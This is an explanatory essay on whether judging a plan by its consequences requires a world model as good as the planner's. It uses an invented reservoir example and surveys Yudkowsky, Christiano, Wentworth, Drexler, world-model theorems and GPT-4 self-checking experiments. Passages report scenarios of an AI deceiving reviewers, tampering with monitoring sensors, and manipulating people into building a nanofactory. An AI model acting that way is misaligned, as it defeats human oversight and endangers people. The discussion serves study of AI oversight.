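# Does judging a plan's consequences require a world model as good as the planner's?

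## What does it mean to judge a plan by its consequences?

Reviewing a plan means deciding whether it should go ahead before anyone carries it out. Governments review dams and motorways, ethics boards review drug trials, and programmers now review code changes proposed by AI systems many times a day. Reviewers can reject some plans without forecasting anything, for example because a plan is unlawful or because the planners skipped a required consultation with neighbours. Judging a plan by its consequences means working out what would happen if it went ahead, and whether that would be better than what would happen otherwise. The planners have usually spent longer on that question and often know more. Some writers on AI safety conclude that nobody can tell good plans from bad ones without understanding the world about as well as the people or machines that made them.

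### The value of a plan

A plan is a sequence of actions proposed in order to bring about a result. It may include conditions, such as "if the snow is deeper than a metre, start two weeks earlier". The planner is the person, organisation or AI system that proposes the plan. The reviewer is whoever must approve, reject or rank plans before anyone acts on them.

Decision theory has a standard way to score a plan. List the possible outcomes, multiply the probability of each one, given the plan, by what it would be worth, and add up:

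value of plan = Σ P(outcome | plan) × worth(outcome)

The outcomes must exclude one another and between them cover everything that might happen.

Suppose a town lies below a reservoir, and in some springs the river floods its lower streets. The engineers who run the dam propose to lower the water by two metres each spring, which would leave room behind the dam for floodwater. The town council has to approve or reject the proposal. The catch is that a reservoir which is low in spring may not be full by summer, when the town needs it for drinking water. Put the cost of a flood at £10 million and of a summer shortage at £4 million, and assume for simplicity that no year brings both. If the council leaves the reservoir alone, the yearly chance of a flood is 10% and of a shortage 5%. Under the plan the chances are 4% and 15%. The expected losses per year (all these figures are as invented as the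 town) are then:

- Leave it alone: 0.10 × £10m + 0.05 × £4m = £1.2m
- Lower it by two metres: 0.04 × £10m + 0.15 × £4m = £1.0m

So the plan is worth £200,000 a year, and the council should approve it. A flood could still come in the first spring, since the chance is 4%, but approval would have been the right decision because the council could only go by what was likely when it voted.

The sum combines the worth of each outcome with its probability. An outcome's worth depends on what the town cares about, and the council and the engineers could disagree about that even if they agreed on all the facts. The probabilities are predictions, and a gap in knowledge between planner and reviewer harms the review mainly by making these predictions worse.

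### World models and search

A world model is whatever a planner or reviewer uses to predict what will follow from an action in a given situation. It might be a computer simulation, a rule of thumb, or knowledge gained from forty years of watching the river. The term is used mostly in AI research. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of predictive models for robots and other machines that act in physical surroundings, defines a world model by its function, which is to predict how the "task-relevant aspects" of the surroundings may evolve, given a history and, optionally, a candidate sequence of actions. A model of the reservoir therefore has to include water levels but not the colour of the boats. According to the survey, a realistic-looking video of the future doesn't prove that the model behind it has captured the effects of a robot's actions. Similarly, a councillor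 might describe a typical spring in the valley very accurately without knowing what two metres less water would change.

For Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, a preprint that surveys over 400 works, the core of a world model is a single step: from the current state and an action, predict the next state. Longer forecasts chain such steps together, and the probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities along it:

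P(path | start, plan) = P(state 1 | start, action 1) × P(state 2 | state 1, action 2) × …

The 15% chance of a shortage is the product of two probabilities. After the spring lowering, there is a 30% chance that the reservoir has not refilled by the end of June. If it has not, there is a 50% chance that the summer is dry enough to cause a shortage (0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15).

Errors also build up along the chain. This is one reason Chu and colleagues treat good one-step prediction and good long-range simulation as separate levels of ability. They set three conditions for long-range simulation, the higher level: the forecast has to stay usable over its whole length, a change in the actions has to shift the forecast in a stable and meaningful direction, and the predicted futures have to obey the laws of the domain (for example, water can't run uphill).

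Making a plan takes search as well as prediction. Search means generating and comparing possible actions, given a world model and a goal. Somebody had to think of lowering the reservoir, and then of lowering it by two metres rather than one or five. *Business World Model* (2026) traces the separation of search from prediction to Fikes and Nilsson, who in 1971 described each action by its preconditions (what must be true beforehand) and its effects (what it changes), and treated planning as a search through the states that such actions could bring about. For example, "open the gates" would have the precondition that the gates work and the effect that the water falls.

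Chu and colleagues make the same distinction in current terms. A world model describes what actions lead to, while another component chooses among the actions to serve an objective. Researchers who conflate the two lose track of whether a failure came from bad prediction or bad search. A world model can also be good without any component that chooses actions, as in the survey's example of a weather emulator. In principle, a reviewer could likewise foresee what a plan would do without having been able to think of it.

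### How a reviewer can fall short of the planner

Chu and colleagues separate three jobs: estimating the current state of the world, predicting what will happen, and choosing actions. They are writing about AI agents, but the division applies well enough to reviewers. A council could be worse placed than its engineers to do any of the three.

It may be **missing facts**. Suppose the engineers know that one of the dam's gates no longer closes tightly, but the council does not. Water keeps leaking out after the reservoir is lowered, so the chance that it is still not full by the end of June is 50%, not 30%. The chance of a shortage rises to 25%, and the expected loss under the plan becomes 0.04 × £10m + 0.25 × £4m = £1.4m, which is worse than doing nothing. Engineers who are responsible for floods but not for the water supply might still propose the plan. The council's reasoning is sound, but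 it approves the plan because it lacks a fact that the engineers could have given it in one sentence.

The council may have a **weaker model**, meaning a poorer grasp of how causes produce effects. Suppose the gates are sound and the council has all the engineers' readings, but it thinks of a flood as a quantity of water. A big storm sends down ten times as much water as the two metres can hold, so the council reckons that the plan cuts the chance of a flood by a tenth, from 10% to 9%. The plan costs £1.5m a year on that figure, and the council rejects it. The engineers understand that the streets flood only in the few hours when the river is at its highest, and that saving space for those hours can keep the river within its banks even though most of the storm's water flows past. Another fifty years of rainfall records would not help the council, because it would do the same division with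 them.

The council may instead have done **less search** than the engineers. Suppose it has all the facts and a sound model, but has considered only the proposal and the status quo, while the engineers have compared several hundred schedules. One of these lowers the water by one metre, and by a second metre only when forecasters expect heavy rain. It gives a 5% chance of a flood and a 7% chance of a shortage, for an expected loss of £0.78m. A council that hasn't thought of this schedule will value the two-metre plan correctly and be right to prefer it to the status quo, but will miss an expected saving of £220,000 a year. If the engineers left the better schedule out of their report because they didn't want to work the gates at night, the council can't discover the omission from its own calculations.

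Real cases mix missing facts with a weaker model, and it can be hard to tell where one ends and the other begins. A hydrologist can draw conclusions from how fast water drains through a particular hillside, but the same fact means almost nothing to someone who doesn't know what follows from it. A working test is whether more facts alone would correct the mistake.

### When the planner is an AI system

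In 2012 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized the idea of an AI that proposes plans and leaves people to act on them. He was replying to Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had suggested modelling advanced AI on Google Maps, which displays a route that the driver can follow or ignore. Karnofsky had sketched a short program that turns the user's request into a scoring rule, predicts and scores the outcome of every possible action, and reports the action with the highest score. This repeats the calculation from the reservoir example for each action, but with one predicted outcome instead of a range of them.

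Yudkowsky objected that the sketch took four unexplained parts for granted:

- a grasp of what the user wants;
- a world model that predicts what actions would lead to;
- a planning element, which has to find a good action by some means other than trying them all;
- a way of explaining the chosen action to the user.

He called all four "magical", meaning only that nobody had yet said how they would work. The world model and the planning element correspond to prediction and search. A human reviewer uses the other two, expressing their wishes through the first part and learning about the plan through the last. In Karnofsky's version, the explanation would break the recommended action into its components and show predictions for different times and under different assumptions. A reviewer with a good world model can compare those predictions with their own, but one with a poor model has little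 to go on except the explanation, which the planner produced.

Eric Drexler's open agency model makes review a standing part of the design. He contrasts it with a single AI agent that has its own goals, forms plans internally and carries them out itself. In an open agency, people supply goals as prompts. Several generative models (systems that, like today's language models, produce many different outputs on request) each draft plans, most of which are discarded. Other AI systems criticise and compare the drafts to help with the selection. Still others carry out the selected plan in small steps, under a budget and a schedule, while separate monitors watch the results and guide revisions. Drexler has large undertakings in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug, though he points out that people already use AI this way when they let it suggest a trip and then make the bookings.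 His later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, extends this approach to superintelligent capabilities, which he thinks people can steer through structured workflows.

Dividing the roles does not limit the ability of whatever fills them. Drexler says explicitly that "arbitrarily-capable models" could take any or all of the jobs, including proposing plans. If people keep the final choice, they may be choosing among plans from systems that predict far better than they do, with advice from critics they may be equally unable to check. Drexler takes some comfort from the form of the plans. Other components have to act on them, so they must exist as descriptions rather than as activity hidden inside a network, and people will often be able to read them. That is a real improvement on a plan nobody can see, but any councillor can read "lower the water to the fourteen-metre mark by 1 April"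 without learning what the river will do in May.

### Estimating, ranking and rejecting

How much a reviewer needs to know also depends on what the decision requires. Estimating a plan's value requires the most knowledge, because an error in the probability or worth of any outcome changes the total. If the true chance of a flood under the two-metre plan is 5% rather than 4%, the expected loss rises by £100,000, which is half the plan's advantage.

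To rank two plans, a reviewer needs to know only the sign of the difference between them, so anything the plans have in common can be ignored. Suppose two versions of the proposal keep the water equally low through the flood season, but one starts refilling in mid-April and the other in June. The council can prefer the April version without knowing how likely floods are or what they cost, as long as it understands that a later start leaves less time to fill. Approving a single plan also means ranking it, against doing nothing. The two-metre plan reduces the chance of a flood by 6 percentage points and raises the chance of a shortage by 10, so it is better than doing nothing if a flood costs more than 10/6, or about 1.7, times as much as a shortage. A council that is sure a flood is at least twice as bad can approve the plan without knowing either cost in pounds. It still needs to know the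 two changes in probability, or at least their ratio, and when two plans are close, a small error in either change can reverse their order.

Rejecting a plan can require even less. Suppose the council refuses any plan with more than a 20% chance of a summer shortage. The plan fails this test with the leaking gate, but the council doesn't have to work out that the chance is 25% to know that. Half of all summers are dry enough to matter, so the council only needs to show that the reservoir stays unfilled more than 40% of the time, and it can do this without considering floods.

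But that is only one bad plan, rejected for one reason. To catch every unacceptable plan, a council has to think of all the ways a plan might be unacceptable, including a surge on the village downstream when the gates open, or banks that slump once the water no longer supports them. This can take knowledge as broad as estimating the value did. The council could instead refuse any plan it cannot follow. Drexler recommends something like this: "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection". The rule needs hardly any world model, but using it means rejecting good plans along with bad ones. In an open agency, where most drafts are discarded anyway, losing a good one does little harm so long as another good one gets through. The council, however, has only one proposal, and if the plan is sound, refusing it costs the town £200,000 a year.

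## Why might judging a plan take as good a model as making it?

To do better than refusing every plan it cannot follow, a council has to work out what a plan would do. There is a short argument that it cannot manage this without knowing as much as the engineers:

1. What makes a plan good or bad is its consequences.
2. Until someone carries the plan out, a reviewer can only predict those consequences, and predicting them takes a world model.
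3. If a plan is better than anything the reviewer could have devised, the planner's model must contain something that the reviewer's model lacks.
4. The reviewer's model therefore fails at the very place where the plan does its good or its harm.

The conclusion is that the reviewer needs a world model as capable as the planner's.

The premises come mainly from Yudkowsky's writing on AI and from a thought experiment about air conditioning. The first needs no defence here, since the subject is how to judge plans by their consequences. The second is nearly right, although a reviewer can sometimes use somebody else's world model, or let the planner carry out one part of a plan before deciding on the rest. Most of the dispute is about whether better plans come from better models, and whether gaps in the reviewer's knowledge must affect the verdict.

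### An air conditioner in the eleventh century

Suppose someone in the eleventh century wants a cooler house. They would understand a proposal to bring in cold river water and run it over nearby surfaces. If a visitor from the future showed them a sketch of an air conditioner instead, they could study it for a week and still have no reason to expect cold air. This example comes from Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want).

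An air conditioner moves heat out of a house by pumping a fluid round a closed loop. The University of Florida's *Compression Refrigeration* lists four components: a compressor, a condenser, an expansion valve and an evaporator. The fluid in a typical modern machine boils at about −26°C at normal air pressure. It boils in the evaporator, inside the house, and takes heat from the room. The compressor then squeezes the vapour, making it hotter than the air outdoors, so it gives up heat to that air in the condenser and turns back into a liquid. The expansion valve lets the pressure drop again, which chills the liquid before it returns to the evaporator. A drawing of the pipes shows none of this. The householder doesn't know that squeezing a gas heats it, that a liquid can boil in freezing weather, or that electricity can drive a pump.

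Arbital uses the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for a situation in which one party knows facts that another lacks, and can use them to form strategies that the other would not recognise in advance as successful.

People in the tenth century had the same brains as people in the twentieth but could not have anticipated twentieth-century methods. People today might be in the same position with a much more capable planner. It would be surprising if the present generation were the first to know all the laws that matter, and some domains are still complicated and poorly understood. Human psychology is the usual example, because people have kept discovering unexpected ways to exploit it.

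But people know some domains very well. Chemists have measured the rules of ordinary reactions precisely and can trace them to the behaviour of molecules, so even an extremely intelligent agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player can only draw against anyone who knows the basic strategy. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large and old universe, is weak evidence of a more general limit. If faster-than-light travel were possible, it would be even harder to explain why nobody has arrived. The comparison with the eleventh century is therefore much more worrying for a plan that works by changing people's minds than for one that relies on familiar chemistry.

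The householder in the story also makes only one kind of mistake, rejecting a good plan. Shown a box of pipes that made no sense to them, they would presumably say no and stay hot, but come to no harm. The more dangerous case is a reviewer who understands a plan, likes it, and misses a harm because they don't know about its causes. From the 1930s, manufacturers filled air conditioners with chlorofluorocarbons, which they preferred to earlier refrigerants because the new gases were neither flammable nor toxic. Chemists didn't work out until the 1970s that these gases could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. A buyer in 1950 who understood exactly how the machine cooled a room would have approved of it, but a reviewer with a model as good as the designers' would have made the same mistake, because the designers didn't know about the threat to ozone either.

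### Yudkowsky's case about AI

Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. His essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a numbered list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. Points 28 to 30 are about whether people can check an AGI's plans.

Yudkowsky argues in point 28 that an AGI smarter than people in some domain will search among options that people never consider and cannot fully foresee. In point 29, he argues that an AGI's outputs take effect through a real world that people only partly understand, so they cannot tell by inspecting an output whether its effects will be good. Point 30 concerns pivotal acts, his term for feats powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. If people cannot already perform such an act, he argues, a plan for it must use things the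 AGI has worked out about the world and they have not. He infers that people will not be competent to work out "all the results" of the plan from their own knowledge. In his view, an AI whose actions people could fully understand in advance would have to be much weaker than they are in the relevant domain.

In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI company, gave their views on every point in the list. Point 28 was among those they agreed with most. On point 29, one member agreed strongly, and another mostly agreed but thought that people might be able to evaluate the AI's reasoning even if they could not evaluate the consequences directly. Point 30 divided them. One objector wrote that checking a plan is easier than generating it, and another rejected the idea of pivotal acts. The sample is small, and the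 members noted that their ratings mixed up whether a point was true with how much it mattered. Even so, some of those who accepted that they could not foresee an AI's options did not accept that they would be unable to check its output.

They were right to treat these as separate claims. A council doesn't have to guess what its engineers will propose, because it gets the proposal in writing. Being unable to foresee the planner's options matters mainly when the plan leaves choices open. If the proposal said "release water whenever the operators think best", the council would be approving actions it had not seen, and would have to predict what the operators might think of.

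### Plans that come from more search

According to point 30, the AGI knows something about the world that people don't, namely that a certain sequence of actions leads to the result they want. But a planner can discover that a sequence works by trying more sequences in the same world model the reviewer has, without knowing anything else that the reviewer doesn't.

In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky imagined asking Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion, why it recommends moving a pawn. The full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations, too many for anyone to read, each ending in a position that the program scores with a formula. The person asking knows the rules and has all the information about the board that Deep Blue has. The scoring formula is a sort of knowledge, but it mostly substitutes for searching further. The person lacks the time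 to follow all the branches, and a faster computer programmed with only the rules could follow more of them.

Chess moves are still hard to judge because their consequences depend on the opponent's replies, and finding the best replies takes a search of its own. If a world model includes the ability to follow long chains of events, the person's model is weaker than Deep Blue's after all.

Rubik's Cube, which Yudkowsky discusses in the same reply, has no opponent and separates the two abilities more cleanly. Anyone can calculate exactly what a series of turns will do. Yet by his account it took fifteen years to prove that some positions need at least twenty moves, and another fifteen to write a program that could solve every position in twenty or fewer. All of the difficulty was in the search. Someone who could never find a twenty-move solution can check one in a minute by making the moves.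 They can't tell whether eighteen moves would have been enough, but they don't need to know that a plan is the best available to approve it.

So the premise that better plans come from better models is false for at least some plans. Finding out how many real plans resemble the cube would require experiments that vary a planner's predictions and its search separately.

Arbital draws a related distinction between two reasons an agent can be unpredictable. The first is that it is more intelligent than the people watching it. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move, for example, could play chess as well as Deep Blue. The second is that it searches among options that people handle badly, even if it is less competent overall. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things are of the second kind. Neither case requires the agent to know facts that people don't.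 People are in the position of the eleventh-century householder only if the agent does know such facts.

### Telling and testing

Even when the planner knows something relevant that the reviewer doesn't, the review will fail only if the reviewer can't learn it, or work around not knowing it, before deciding. Arbital's example meets this condition by stipulating that nobody runs the air conditioner or explains how it works, although any householder would ask for those two things first.

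The visitor could probably explain the machine in an afternoon. The householder already knows that wet skin feels cold in a breeze, so evaporation is partly familiar, and the visitor could use a piston and a closed tube to show that squeezing air heats it. The householder would then have good reason to expect the machine to work, but would still know almost nothing else that the visitor knows, including how to build the compressor. In this case, a reviewer who couldn't judge the plan becomes able to do so by learning a tiny part of the planner's model.

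Other lessons are much longer. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, makes this point in *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023). A reader can check a formal proof one step at a time, and could even give each step to a different person. A complex informal argument may depend on a way of thinking that the reader has to learn first and can't pick up from a small piece of the argument. The council could learn about the leaking gate in a sentence, but correcting its idea of a flood would take a course in how rivers behave during a storm. If the reviewer has to learn everything the planner knows about the subject, then the argument was right that judging the plan takes as good a model as making it, and wrong only in suggesting that the reviewer can't get one. Another problem is that the teacher is usually the planner, who wants the plan approved.

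A reviewer can test a prediction without learning the theory behind it. The householder could switch on the air conditioner and put a hand in front of it. Yudkowsky's other example from 2012 was an AI that claims a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. People who ask why cannot confirm for themselves even that the protein will fold into the shape the AI predicts. But they could make the protein in a laboratory and measure its shape. They can now also run the sequence through AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Neither method requires the reviewer to understand why the protein folds that way.

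The protein's shape is only one of the claims in the plan. Finding out whether the protein cures anybody takes experiments on cells, then on animals and finally on patients, and each experiment carries out a small part of the plan to decide about the rest. That is acceptable if the small part is safe and resembles the whole. In the scenario Yudkowsky sketches in *AGI Ruin*, the small part isn't safe. An AI emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, and persuades somebody to mix the results in a beaker, where they assemble into the first stage of a factory for microscopic machines. A laboratory that mixed the proteins to find out what they do would be carrying out the attack. This is why the essay stresses getting the first dangerous attempt right. Yudkowsky thinks people could solve the problems he lists if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

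Tests can also miss a plan's consequences by measuring the wrong thing. Somebody who tested an air conditioner in 1950 by feeling the air it blew out would have learned that it worked, but not that its refrigerant could damage the ozone layer.

### How much does the reviewer need to know?

The argument concludes that the reviewer needs a model "as capable as the planner's", which could mean several things. On the strongest reading, the reviewer must match the planner overall. This doesn't follow from the premises, which are only that the reviewer lacks some knowledge that bears on this plan. The engineers know a great deal about concrete and turbines that has nothing to do with when to lower the water. The stronger conclusion needs a further premise, that the reviewer must judge many plans, each depending on a different piece of knowledge. That could be true of a regulator who has to approve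 whatever an AI system proposes in every branch of science, but it isn't true of a council voting once on a reservoir.

A more modest conclusion is that the reviewer must match the planner on the points that decide this plan. It fits the premises better, but even this can ask for too much. Let p be the chance that the reservoir has not refilled by the end of June, and keep the other figures for the two-metre plan as they were. Its expected losses in millions of pounds, from floods and then from shortages in dry summers, are lower than those of doing nothing when:

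0.4 + (p × 0.5 × 4) < 1.2, which means p < 0.4

The engineers might have a detailed simulation of the valley that puts p at 30%. A council with a much cruder model, which can only place p between 20% and 35%, would make the same decision. The leaking gate changes the decision because it raises p to 50%, which is above the threshold. If the council trusts the other figures, it can know less than the engineers even about how the reservoir refills, but it does have to know that refilling is the thing to ask about.

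The weakest conclusion is that the reviewer needs to know only enough to reject bad plans. Karnofsky, whose idea Yudkowsky criticised in 2012, later compared humanity to an eight-year-old who has to hire somebody to run a company. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on Cold Takes, he suggests that the child might get the candidates to criticise one another, then find the best one by verifying only some basic factual claims. This would require almost no knowledge of business. It depends, however, on the candidates exposing each other's faults, and on their disagreements being settled by facts that a child can check.

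Point 30 of *AGI Ruin* is about predicting all the results of a plan, a very high standard that human planners rarely meet with their own plans. Elsewhere in the essay, Yudkowsky says he would accept an AGI that performed a pivotal task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. A reviewer applying that second standard could be ignorant of most of the results, as long as they could tell whether mass death was likely. Yudkowsky could answer that this is still hard, because the reviewer has to rule out every route to disaster, including routes through parts of physics or psychology that they know nothing about. This is a good answer for a powerful plan from an AI that may be trying to deceive the reviewer, but if applied to ordinary proposals, such as lowering a reservoir, it would justify refusing almost all of them.

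### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, responded to *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He calls the claim that people couldn't check an AI's pivotal plans "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He argues that it doesn't match experience in research and development, where verifying work is much easier than producing it in almost every field.

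Christiano also doubts that an AI's advantage would have to come from deeper knowledge. AI systems might understand much the same things as people but slightly better, or might understand less and make up for it by being fast and cheap. They might build scientific knowledge through reasoning and inquiry that human scientists would recognise. He thinks AI could transform the world through speed and low cost well before it understood much that people don't. If so, most plans people had to review in the meantime would come from more search and labour, as with the cube, and fewer would depend, like the air conditioner, on knowledge the reviewers lacked. He presents this as a plausible possibility, not a forecast, and thinks Yudkowsky dismisses it too confidently.

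Christiano doesn't think people will always be able to check an AI's plans. In a footnote he lists difficulties his own group had described, one of which closely resembles the air conditioner example. An AI might tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it, by exploiting facts or ways of reasoning so unfamiliar that people would not recognise the tampering even after examining the proposed actions for a very long time. He also expects AI systems to become "wildly superhuman" eventually. He and Yudkowsky therefore agree that some plans will be beyond human review. They disagree about how common such plans will be while people still have to decide what to do about AI, and neither offers measurements. Christiano's appeal to research and development is a judgement from experience, mostly of people checking other people's work.

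The best answer to Christiano comes from John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). Wentworth accepts that many properties of a product or plan are easy to check. But he argues that if even one property that people need in order to survive an AI system is hard to check, they cannot safely leave aligning that system to somebody else, however many other properties they can verify.

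Wentworth gives his sore neck as an example of how a property can escape attention. Many times over the years, the position of his chair or screen has made him hold his head at an awkward angle. He adjusted without noticing, and the pain came much later. He thinks most of the things in his house are bad in ways like this, and that manufacturers have no reason to fix faults buyers don't notice. A commenter on the post, however, said that when he looks into popular products, he mostly discovers clever features he had missed. Wentworth says the question is testable, but that investigating enough products to settle it would be expensive.

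Other commenters objected that Wentworth had changed the subject. Christiano had claimed that checking is easier than producing, and Wentworth was arguing that checking is often hard. These claims can both be true. Suppose that designing a safe AI system took 100 units of understanding and checking the design took 60. Checking would be much easier than designing, but a reviewer with 40 units still couldn't do it. If Christiano is right, the argument that a reviewer's model must be as good as the planner's fails, but a particular reviewer still needs enough understanding to check the particular plan.

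Wentworth's answer doesn't imply that the reviewer needs a world model as good as the planner's either. If a plan has one vital property that is hard to check, the reviewer needs a good model of that property but can know less than the planner about everything else. The reviewer must first find out which property it is, though, and Wentworth thinks people who delegate work often fail at this stage because they don't know what to pay attention to.

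## Is predicting the world or searching for actions the hard part of planning?

More search alone can produce a better plan for solving a Rubik's Cube. How much this helps reviewers depends on how many real planning problems are like the cube. If search is the hard part, a reviewer with the planner's world model can check a plan they could never have found. But a written plan saves the reviewer very little work when the hard part is predicting what its actions will do.

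### Delivery rounds and interest rates

A van driver with 15 parcels can visit the addresses in 15 × 14 × … × 1 different orders, which is about 1.3 trillion. To check whether a proposed route fits into an eight-hour shift, a reviewer only has to add up 16 journey times, including the trips from the depot and back. The dispatcher's software may have compared millions of routes, but the reviewer doesn't have to repeat those comparisons.

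The reviewer does need the right journey times. If only the dispatcher knows that a bridge is closed, the reviewer will get the wrong total. The cube is unusually easy to predict, because all of it is visible and a given turn always has the same effect.

At the other extreme, a central bank setting interest rates usually chooses between holding them and moving them up or down by a quarter or half of a percentage point. These options are easy to list, but their effects are hard to predict. The effects on prices and jobs take a year or more to appear and depend on how firms, borrowers and foreign investors react, and economists looking at the same figures disagree about them. A reviewer who knows what the bank has chosen still has to predict these effects, which is nearly all the work. If the bank's economists understand the economy better than the reviewer, they have an advantage in the hardest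 part of the decision.

Most plans need some prediction and some search. The reservoir engineers compared several hundred schedules, but to do so they had to predict how fast the reservoir would refill and how high the river would rise in a storm.

### What a planner with many goals must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that is good at enough long tasks must have learned how its surroundings work. Their theorem is about a simplified world with a finite number of states, where each action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent can get from any state to any other, sees the current state in full, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

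A goal in this world is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists. Each sub-goal must be met now, at the next step, or eventually. For example, a maintenance robot could have the goal of either completing every step of a repair or finding an engineer and raising the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest list.

An agent generalises to multi-step goals, in the theorem's sense, if it does nearly as well as possible at every goal up to some depth n. If the best possible agent would succeed at a goal with probability q, this one must succeed with probability at least (1 − δ)q, where δ is a maximum failure rate that applies to all the goals. The definition doesn't require the agent to contain a simulator or to reason in any particular way.

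The proof recovers the world's probabilities from the agent's choices between pairs of bets. Suppose an AI system runs the dam and has to lower the water every spring. Each year, there is a 30% chance that the reservoir does not refill by the end of June, independently of other years. The system is told to *either* hoist a red flag and then have the reservoir fail to refill in at most k of the next ten years, *or* hoist a blue flag and then have it fail in more than k. The flags only show which bet the system has taken.

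With k = 2, the red bet wins with probability 38% and the blue bet with 62%, so a perfect agent hoists the blue flag. With k = 3, the red bet wins with probability 65%, so the agent switches to red. Someone who knows nothing about the valley can infer from the switch that the median is three failures in ten years, so the chance of failure is about 30%. If a leaking gate had raised the chance to 50%, the agent would have switched at k = 5.

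Bets over more years give a finer estimate. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, but it can't be far out, because a badly wrong bet would break the limit on its failure rate. If p is the true probability, the theorem guarantees that

error ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Each year of the bet adds two sub-goals (lower the water, then get the right result) and the flag adds one, so a ten-year bet has a depth of 21. If p is 30% and the agent is at least 90% as successful as the best possible one, the error is at most 15 percentage points with ten-year bets, 5 with hundred-year bets and 1.5 with thousand-year bets. The agent's failure rate makes less difference than the length of the bet. With hundred-year bets, the error is at most 6.5 points even if the agent is only half as successful as the best possible one.

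The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an event has a 1% chance, the hundred-year bets allow an error of about one percentage point, so an agent could pass them all without telling 1% from zero. Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent may never have needed to learn some unlikely transitions. A planner could therefore be excellent at ordinary long tasks and know nothing about the rare disaster that a reviewer most wants to rule out.

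They also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not have a world model. Nobody can recover even rough probabilities from its choices. This makes sense, because an agent can pick the action more likely to succeed without knowing either action's chance of success.

In a small experiment, agents were trained in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions, and their choices were used to reconstruct a model of that world. The model's average error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate in the theorem. This happened even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem's conditions rule out.

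The assumptions leave out a lot of the real world, where much is hidden and the rules change. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that choose partly at random and to worlds they cannot fully see, provided that δ is below one half. He acknowledged that the second extension relies on odd goals. They have no deadlines, so after taking its bet the agent can wander at random until the required events happen. He thinks a penalty for delay might make the result false. The goals also refer to states the agent may be unable to see, so it can achieve a goal without knowing it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be perfect without understanding the underlying world.

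The theorem partly supports the argument about reviewers. It makes it very plausible that a planner with wide abilities knows a lot, but it doesn't imply that the planner with the better plan has the better model. Richens and colleagues allow that an agent may know its world well and still fail because it plans badly.

The proof has a more awkward consequence for reviewers than for planners, though. Each bet is a comparison of two plans. A reviewer who could rank every such pair correctly would reveal the refill probability just as the agent does, and so would have to know it as precisely. That applies to a regulator who must judge any plan in any field, but not to the council, which has only one pair to rank. (It might also recover a model from a capable planner and use that for its review.)

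### Game programs with and without search

Search and knowledge can partly replace each other, as game-playing programs show. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) started with the rules of chess, shogi or Go, so it could predict the immediate effect of any move perfectly. It improved by playing against itself. A neural network proposed moves and estimated who was winning, and a search followed the most promising moves several turns ahead.

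MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, had to learn from experience what moves would lead to. As Rodionov notes in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), it learned to predict only the rewards, position values and moves that planning requires, rather than to reproduce everything it saw. It still matched AlphaZero at the board games. Learning to predict was manageable because MuZero could play as many games as it needed and lose them without doing any harm. A central bank can't learn the effects of its policies this way.

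Other researchers cut back the search. Hamrick and colleagues (2021), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, reduced MuZero's search and found that search helped most during training. After training, looking a short way ahead was often enough, except in the tasks that needed the most exact reasoning. Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a network that played fast chess at grandmaster strength without looking ahead at all. They trained it on evaluations from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that searches very deeply, so Stockfish had done much of the search beforehand and the network had learned from the results.

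This makes it less clear what it means for a reviewer to have "the same model" as the planner. A chess grandmaster has developed a sense of which positions are good through years of working out where moves lead, and a reviewer doesn't get that sense by reading the rules.

### When GPT-4 checked its own plans

Experiments with language models have more cleanly separated finding a plan from checking it. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, tested a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on puzzles with fixed and complete rules. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a diagram so that no two linked points match. The other puzzles, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, used STRIPS, Fikes and Nilsson's style of planning,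 which describes actions by their preconditions and effects. In Blocksworld, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with its terms disguised.

In the first set-up, GPT-4 gave one answer to each of 100 problems per puzzle. In the second, it checked its own answer, criticised it and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In the third, a conventional program did the checking. For plans, this program stepped through the actions and checked that each precondition held and that the final state met the goal. The researchers also tried leaving out the criticism and asking GPT-4 the same question up to 25 times, until the program accepted an answer.

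| Puzzle | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program checks and reports the first error | Program checks up to 25 fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 14% |

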